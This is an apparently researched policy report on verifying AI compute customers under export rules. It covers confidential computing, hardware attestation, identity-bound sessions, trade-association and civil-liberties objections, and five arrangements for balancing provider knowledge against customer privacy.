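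Baker and colleagues propose on-chip certificates that show which code and data produced a model or an answer. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could prevent the owner from skipping or deleting certificates. This would cover more than the retailer's checking program, which can check only sessions that start with it. A stricter version would stop chips from running any workload that broke the rules, but whoever controlled the approvals could also shut down lawful work.

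In one proposal, these on-chip methods are one of six "layers", each of which could in theory verify compliance without the others. Two more layers use separate devices: network taps that record a sample of the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Anyone cheating would have to get past every layer in use, so a flaw in one would do less damage.

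Network taps would be awkward to use with confidential computing because much of the traffic they recorded would be encrypted. The customer would have to decrypt the recordings, perhaps in a trusted cluster that released only the result of the comparison. Whistleblower programs need no such equipment, since an engineer at the Polish company may know about its secret client in Beijing. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

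### What people have built and tested

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops software for confidential audits. Baker and colleagues report that the pilot used existing confidential computing products for AI safety evaluations. In such an evaluation, the tester cannot copy the model, and the developer cannot see the questions and prepare the model for them. The pilot is the closest precedent for a government obtaining evidence from inside a TEE. However, an evaluation tests one model, while the retailer has to prove what 125 servers did for a month. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break into current versions of the technology.

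*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar procedure and a prototype that its developers tried on Meta's Llama 3.1. The auditor and the model's owner load the model, the test code and the questions into a TEE, which runs the tests. The signed results go into a public registry, so users can check whether they are using the model that passed. Without this check, a company could submit a cautious model for testing and offer the public a different one. Scher and Thiergart also want evidence that the evaluated code and weights are the same as those used in training or deployment.

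| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Confidential mode and attestation on AI chips | In commercial use |
| Confidential safety evaluation | UK pilot and a research prototype |
| Certificates linking a model to its code and data | Limited open-source version |
| Certificates that an owner cannot skip or delete | Proposed |
| Logged copies of weights, checked against a training transcript | Proposed, with no reliable test for fakes |
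| Tamper-resistant meter inside the chip | Proposed, with no working prototype |

Proofs about training are less advanced than proofs about finished models. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had explored training proofs less, and noted that one proposed method for verifying training data required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying compute workloads and verifying training data as unsolved technical problems.

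In the April 2026 survey, Ansari rated each hardware mechanism on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Providers can already use billing records, but cryptographic proof of training is among the least mature mechanisms. On-chip metering falls under "requires R&D", the category for plausible ideas without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and wide deployment would take another four. A project started now would therefore take five and a half to eight years.

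Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic in November 2024. They thought engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. This would avoid waiting for a new generation of hardware, but the work needs funding first.

### Tying a session to a verified company

An attestation identifies the chip and the software, but not the company using them. A provider could close this gap by linking each session to the digital credential that a company received after an ownership check:

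1. The checking program creates its keys inside the TEE, as in the retailer's case.
2. The company signs the new public key, its contract number and the provider's nonce with the private key that belongs to its credential.
3. The checking program verifies the signature. The hardware then issues an attestation report containing a hash of the session's public key, the company's registration number and the nonce.
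4. The provider confirms that the credential is still valid, that the registration number matches the contract, and that the report comes from one of its own servers.
5. The checking program accepts commands only from people whose credentials show that they work for the company. It ends the session if the company does not sign again within 24 hours.

With this arrangement, a stolen or resold password would not be enough to start a session. If a reseller's clients had to use their own credentials, the provider would see a new registration number whenever the reseller took on a new client. The Polish company could issue staff credentials to engineers in Beijing, but it would be signing false statements that they were its employees. The provider would not have to see employees' names, since the checking program could encrypt and store them for an investigator with a court order.

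Companies and their employees can already obtain vLEI credentials, and confidential chips already sign attestation reports. Combining the two would mostly require agreement on a common format and on which issuers to trust.

Shavit proposed an international directory of who owns each AI chip. Inspectors would check chips' serial numbers against it to make sure that owners had not secretly sold any. For rented chips, the directory would identify only the provider, so an investigator would need the provider's records to find the customer's name.

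Identity-bound keys can't stop a company from acting for someone else. An employee at a company in Warsaw could type in commands sent from Beijing, and the session would look the same as any other. The company could also keep full control of the cluster and deliver the finished model to someone in Beijing.

### What a valid proof can miss

The Polish company could pass every test of its code, data and total compute without the provider learning that a client in Beijing had ordered the model. The training program's hash would be the same with or without that client. The checking program could encrypt the finished weights so that only a named recipient could open them, but the Polish company would name itself, decrypt the weights and send them to the client.

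Frequent software changes may be the greater nuisance for an honest customer. A retailer may update its recommender system several times a day, and each new version has a different hash. If the auditor had to approve every update before it ran, engineers might wait days to release a small fix. The checking program could instead let new versions run immediately and log their hashes, while the retailer kept the source code for later inspection.

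Suppose the retailer released 600 versions in a year and six of them broke the rules. An auditor who read 60 at random would have about a 47 percent chance of finding at least one of the six, and would need to read about 190 for a 90 percent chance. A forbidden version might also have run for months before the auditor found it. To limit this risk, the provider could require advance approval for changes to what the software produces, such as a feature that writes product descriptions, and leave other changes to later inspection.

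A proof covers only the machines that take part in it. A lab could prove that it stayed below 10²⁶ operations at one provider and continue training the model at another. The second provider could ask for a certificate with the hash of any model the lab brought, but changing a single weight would produce a new hash, and the lab could claim that the model came from somewhere else. Shavit points out that people can copy a finished model without detection and run it on consumer graphics cards.

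All the signatures depend on the chip makers' keys, so a leaked key or a serious design flaw would undermine every proof that relied on it. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Makers can fix many such flaws with new firmware, but some are in the hardware itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

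A provider can protect itself against reports forged with a stolen key by accepting reports only from its own servers, which customers usually cannot touch. A regulator has less protection, because the provider might help the customer cheat.

BIS may trust American chip makers, but a Chinese retailer may not, and two rival governments would probably disagree about which manufacturer to trust. Shavit recommends that makers publish the designs of the circuits that hold the keys, and noted in 2023 that NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to adopt an open design called Caliptra. An inspector would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the design. To check this, Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer and examining them under a microscope.

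## The trade-off between provider knowledge and customer privacy

A customer can prove facts about a hidden workload only if it agrees to run a checking program, so governments must decide how much evidence to demand and who should see it. Demanding too much could expose the customer's models and data to a competitor or a thief, while demanding too little could let a company that passes every identity check do prohibited work on chips that nobody can inspect.

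### What customers and governments could lose

An AI developer's most valuable property on a rented cluster is usually the trained model. The 200-billion-weight model in the earlier example took about 17 million chip-hours to train, which would cost $34 million at $2 per chip-hour. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 400 gigabytes, so a thief could carry it away on a laptop.

A cloud provider may also compete with its customers. Heim and colleagues note that many prominent AI companies either run large cloud businesses or partner with a company that does, as OpenAI does with Microsoft. Google, for example, rents out chips and also makes Gemini. If the law required Google to inspect the code of a start-up renting its chips, the start-up would have to trust Google's inspectors not to pass on what they learned. A contract could forbid this, but the start-up would struggle to prove that a rival's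 new idea came from an inspection.

Foreign customers don't want the US government to know how and why they use cloud services, according to *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) by ITIF, a US think tank. ITIF also warned that reports on AI training could reveal trade secrets. Hospitals and banks have a further concern because their workloads contain other people's personal data.

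Governments worry about what verified customers might do with computing power when providers cannot see how it is used. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers that BIS cited for its November 2026 rule: faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and shifts in the military balance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that cloud access is now one of the easiest ways for companies to get around chip export controls. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that an account check may not show who benefits from the computing.

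Neither side can easily undo its loss. A developer cannot retrieve stolen weights, and closing a customer's account does not let a government recover a model the customer has already copied elsewhere.

### How much researchers want providers to check

Egan and Heim favored a check limited mainly to the customer's identity and the quantity of compute. They argued that this involved no privacy trade-off, because the provider already has the usage figures. They expected more intrusive requirements to provoke an industry backlash, and cited the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple, which had refused to help unlock an iPhone. But they conceded that confidential services make it harder to verify a customer's stated purpose, and called for research into methods that preserve privacy.

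Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers in 2024. Providers would protect customers' models and keep records, but also verify facts about workloads and cut off customers who broke the rules. For example, they might check that a developer had followed rules on training data, or refuse to run a model that lacked a required license. The plan would extend the checks to American customers, whom the 2024 proposed rule largely exempted.

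Neither proposal has providers routinely reading customers' code, but they differ on whether customers should have to prove anything about the work itself. Shavit would go further and let inspectors repeat parts of a training run, because he wants a system that works even if the developer is determined to cheat.

The narrow check is enough for a rule that depends on who the customer is and how many chips it rents. The wider checks could help with the Dutch retailer's exemption, but they would probably still miss the Polish company's secret client.

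### Trade associations' objections to the 2024 proposal

i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, most of them small or medium-sized, said in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that the reporting duty in the 2024 proposal assumed providers know more than they do. It told the Commerce Department that these companies cannot monitor customers' workloads and probably lack the expertise to judge whether an AI model meets technical conditions. It asked the department to let providers rely on customers' certifications.

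Outside measurements are a partial solution because they can probably reveal large-scale training and its approximate size. But i2Coalition was right that a provider cannot tell from outside whether a model could help with cyberattacks, which was one of the conditions for a report. An honest customer would supply this information in a certification, and if a customer lied, the government could at least act on the false statement.

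The associations also objected that identity checks would reach almost everyone. A provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking Americans too, and i2Coalition feared that the proposal's broad definitions could cover blogs and shared family photos. This objection is much weaker against a rule limited to large clusters. ITIF complained that customers could stay just below any compute threshold. They could, but providers can make this harder by adding up the compute used by related accounts.

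Several commenters expected criminals to evade the checks. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) mentioned disguised internet addresses, compromised passwords and stolen identities. The association, whose members include major cloud companies, also pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that takes over other people's routers instead of renting servers. In 2023, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of US infrastructure.

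That conclusion does not apply directly to large AI clusters. A hacker may need one server for an afternoon, while a developer training a leading model needs thousands of chips for months. The developer has to pay bills too large for a stolen credit card and often negotiates directly with the provider. Shell companies remain a problem, as the Megaspeed case suggests, but the provider has more time and money to investigate them.

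The government estimated that each identity check would cost $39, but i2Coalition cited a survey of banks that put the cost of a customer review at $500 to $4,500 and the time at 31 to 210 days. Even $4,500 is tiny compared with the revenue from a large cluster. The cost of building the system is a greater burden. One i2Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and might spend more than $1 million, nearly a third of what 760 H100s would earn in 90 days at $2 per chip-hour.

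The associations preferred programs for detecting abuse. Detection does not always require access to customers' workloads, which i2Coalition had said providers cannot monitor. CCIA mentioned "blackbox monitoring", which means watching a system from outside, and systems for handling abuse reports. Providers can use both with confidential computing.

Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, feared that the proposal would drive foreign customers away from American providers. He asked the department to drop the identity requirement, narrow it to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempt customers from allies such as NATO members. Narrowing the rule this way would spare many honest companies, but it could also exempt the Polish company with the secret Chinese client. It would also exempt the Dutch applicant owned from Shenzhen, unless the provider first checked who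 owned it.

### Civil-liberties objections

Civil-liberties groups worried more about the identity records than about the workload. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, argued in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that providers with large stores of customer data would attract government demands and cyberattacks. It warned of harm to civil society organizations and marginalized people. It also noted that senior managers could be personally liable for some failures, which would give them a reason to collect too much information. In *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), the Consumer Choice Center saw a threat to free speech online.

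A high threshold addresses most of the privacy concern, because a dissident does not need 758 H100s to publish a blog. However, a government could lower the threshold later, and Egan and Heim want it to be adjustable. CCIA feared that foreign governments would copy the American rules and use them against journalists and human rights workers. A law could reduce this risk by limiting the checks to large AI clusters and requiring the legislature to approve any extension to other services.

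Confidential computing does not protect these identity records, because they stay outside the TEE. A human rights group could use a TEE to hide its documents from the provider and still have its directors' names and home addresses exposed.

### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule avoids some of the earlier objections. It applies only above a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, so it does not cover bloggers. It also covers American chips in foreign data centers, which makes it less of a special burden on American cloud companies. Its license test focuses on restricted-country companies, much as Voci suggested, although data centers still have to check other customers' ownership to identify those companies.

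Early political reactions concerned access more than privacy. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the closing of "dangerous export control loopholes". China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and threatened countermeasures.

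Law firms focused on compliance and the dispute over legal authority. Morrison Foerster suggested that affected companies consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or through trade associations.

i2Coalition's objection about visibility still applies to intermediaries and to customers claiming the recommender exemption, since both depend on facts a provider may be unable to see. A data center that has to satisfy its chip supplier could pass the pressure on to these customers, so a customer that wanted to keep its workload hidden would have to offer some other evidence.

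### Where the comparison with banks fails

ITIF called bank reporting a bad, or at least incomplete, model for cloud companies, because banks see the content of transactions, while cloud companies generally don't see their customers' content. Renting out a confidential cluster is more like renting out a safe-deposit box. The bank knows who holds the key and when they visit, but not what is inside.

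Confidential computing leaves much of the KYC process intact, as the table shows.

| Step in a bank's KYC process | What a provider can do with a confidential cluster | What might replace the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer and its owners | All of it | Nothing needed |
| Assess the risk | Most of it, but the stated purpose may be false | A signed declaration about the purpose and any clients |
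| Monitor for unusual activity | Follow chip-hours, logins, payments, traffic and power | Regular attested statements |
| Investigate an alert | Question the customer, but not examine the work | Attested evidence or an independent auditor |
| Report a suspicion | Report the outside signs | The customer's answer, or its refusal to answer |

Customer privacy limits providers most when they investigate suspicious activity. A bank that investigates large transfers to a bakery can see the amounts and the senders, then decide whether the bakery's explanation fits. But suppose a compute provider notices that every night the Dutch retailer's chips draw power in a pattern typical of training. The retailer says it is retraining its recommender system. The provider can compare this answer with the size and timing of the work, but it cannot examine the model to confirm it.

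Providers rarely inspect workloads, so what confidential computing takes away is their option to inspect one after an alert. Any replacement needs to restore a way to answer specific questions about a workload, but it need not give the provider continuous access.

ITIF identified other differences between banks and cloud companies. US banks have legal protection when they report suspicions, while a cloud company might face a lawsuit for disclosing customer records. A bank can report every cash transaction above $10,000, but nobody has an equally simple measure of suspicious computing. Banks also mostly send information to the government, whereas defenders against cyberattacks need a continuous two-way exchange.

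Voci objected that banks have international standards for identity checks and cloud companies have none. According to Egan and Heim, the Financial Action Task Force sets the standards for banks in 40 recommendations, and a separate network connects 166 national financial intelligence units. However, US banks had reporting duties in the 1970s, before the task force was created in 1989. A national rule for compute providers is less effective without a global standard, but banking history suggests that a country need not wait for one.

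In some respects, compute providers have an easier task than banks. They have far fewer large customers, and their own meters record how much compute each customer uses. A training run can last months, while a payment may take seconds, so a provider may have time to investigate and shut off the chips before the run finishes.

### Identity files and data-protection law

The identity file for a large corporate customer may still contain personal data, such as the owners' birth dates and home addresses. Regulators can limit how much of this data providers must collect, as the Commerce Department did when it dropped national identification numbers from its 2024 proposal.

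CCIA said such a collection could conflict with the data minimization principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under that principle, a company should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. CCIA also counted 16 US states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws by April 2024. Voci noted that many privacy laws may also cover email addresses, internet addresses and employees' usernames.

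Login records could therefore become the larger privacy problem. The Dutch applicant has two directors and few beneficial owners, but 200 engineers might log in to its cluster over two years. A provider that stored every internet address and access time would have a detailed record of when and where they worked. It could still detect logins from a restricted country if it stored only the country and date of ordinary logins and kept full addresses only for suspicious ones. If an outside verifier checked the owners' passports, the provider would not need to keep copies.

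Keeping customer files for longer helps investigators but gives less protection to the people named in them. Suppose Megaspeed had rented chips and closed its account in November 2023, when its ownership changed. Under the two-year retention period in the 2024 proposal, the provider could have deleted the file in November 2025, a year before the US government put Megaspeed on the Entity List. A provider could delete passport copies soon after checking them but keep the company's registration number, ownership chart and chip-hours for longer.

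The Global Network Initiative argued that the proposed reports on AI training would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which bars certain providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation raised the same concern under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which contains the Stored Communications Act, and listed customer consent among the exceptions. A provider could require customers to consent before renting a large cluster, but a customer with no alternative provider might not regard that as a free choice.

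Foreign customers mainly fear the CLOUD Act. Voci describes it as a legal process that lets US law enforcement obtain data from American cloud providers even if the data is stored abroad. ITIF says France already uses this possibility to justify rules that effectively exclude American companies from its trusted cloud label. ITIF expected identity rules to give France another argument for doing so.

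Confidential computing would address European concerns about the workload, but not about the identity file, login records or chip-hours. Foreign governments might demand records too, and CCIA warned that some could obtain those that foreign resellers collect under American rules.

A reseller's customer list also has commercial value. According to i2Coalition, forcing resellers to share it with their suppliers would significantly harm the resellers, since a supplier could approach the customers directly. The reseller could instead give the names to an independent verifier, which would tell the supplier whether any customer needed a license.

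### Five possible arrangements

The table compares five ways to divide knowledge among the provider, the government and an outsider with no lawful access to the records, such as a competitor or thief.

| Arrangement | What the provider learns | What the government learns | What an outsider learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and metering only | Owners, chip-hours and outside measurements | Records it receives or lawfully demands | Identity and usage records if they leak | A verified customer does prohibited work or hides a client |
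| Contractual declarations with audit rights | Also the stated purpose and clients, and the workload during an audit | Declarations and audit findings on request | Declarations and findings if they leak | The customer lies, or changes its software before the audit |
| Attested claims | Also agreed facts about the workload | The same facts, if the provider passes them on | Usually nothing about the workload, unless the parties publish the result | Someone forges a report, or the work happens on other machines |
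| Inspection by an independent auditor | The auditor's conclusion | The auditor's report | Code or trade secrets if the auditor's files leak | The auditor is careless or too close to the customer |
| No confidential mode above a set size | Potentially the whole workload | Potentially the whole workload, through a court order | Code, data and weights after a successful break-in | A thief steals the model, or the provider never looks |

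Identity checks and metering would be enough for the Irish subsidiary with a parent in Shenzhen, because its ownership and chip count determine whether it needs a license. This arrangement is cheap and keeps the workload private. It should come before the other arrangements in any case, since a proof about a workload has little value if nobody knows which company to hold responsible.

Declarations would give the Polish company another chance to reveal its client, and if it still hid the client, it would have to make a false statement. An audit right is less useful if the customer uses a TEE, because the company could replace a forbidden program before opening the workload to inspectors. The contract could require a log of software hashes from the start, so that inspectors could check whether the program they saw was the one that had run earlier. If the provider develops competing models,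 an outside firm should carry out the audit.

Attested claims suit the Dutch retailer because the exemption depends on a specific fact about its software. They reveal little to the provider and can cover every hour of the rental. But the customer must prepare its software for the checks, and everyone must trust the hardware. Requiring this evidence from every large customer would impose a considerable burden where ownership and chip-hours are already enough to settle the legal question.

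An independent auditor would see more than the provider, which may worry a developer with valuable secrets. But the auditor could also look beyond the rented chips by interviewing engineers, reading client contracts and following payments, and so might find the Polish company's client even if every technical check had missed it. Such investigations are expensive and infrequent, so they make most sense for very large orders or unresolved warning signs.

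A ban on confidential mode for large clusters would make inspection possible but would not guarantee it. Most providers would probably still not inspect workloads, and the Polish company's client might still appear in none of its files. Customers could also avoid the ban by splitting their orders. A customer that wanted 5,000 chips could place eight orders for 625 chips, each below a limit of 757, and keep confidential mode for all of them unless the providers noticed that the orders were connected.

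The ban would also make model weights easier to steal. A dishonest administrator, or a hacker who had taken over the hypervisor, could read weights that a TEE would have hidden. This would work against the purpose of the export rules, since a restricted country that stole an advanced model would not need to rent chips to train it. Heim and colleagues want providers to help prevent such theft, but the ban would take away one of their tools for doing so. The ban could also expose the prompts of a large inference service's users, even if the service had nothing to hide from regulators.

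A more limited approach would start with identity checks and metering for every customer above the threshold, then add declarations about clients and purpose. The provider would ask for attested claims only when a legal requirement depended on the content of the work, and would call in an auditor when the customer's answers did not match what it could observe from outside the workload. If a customer refused both attested claims and an audit, the provider could withdraw confidential mode, and the customer would have to provide evidence, accept less protection or leave.

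Chip sellers may impose stricter terms before governments do. In November 2026, NVIDIA told data center operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A seller that can set this limit could also demand restrictions on confidential mode. Customers would then lose protection through a supply contract, without the public comment period they could use to object to a government rule.
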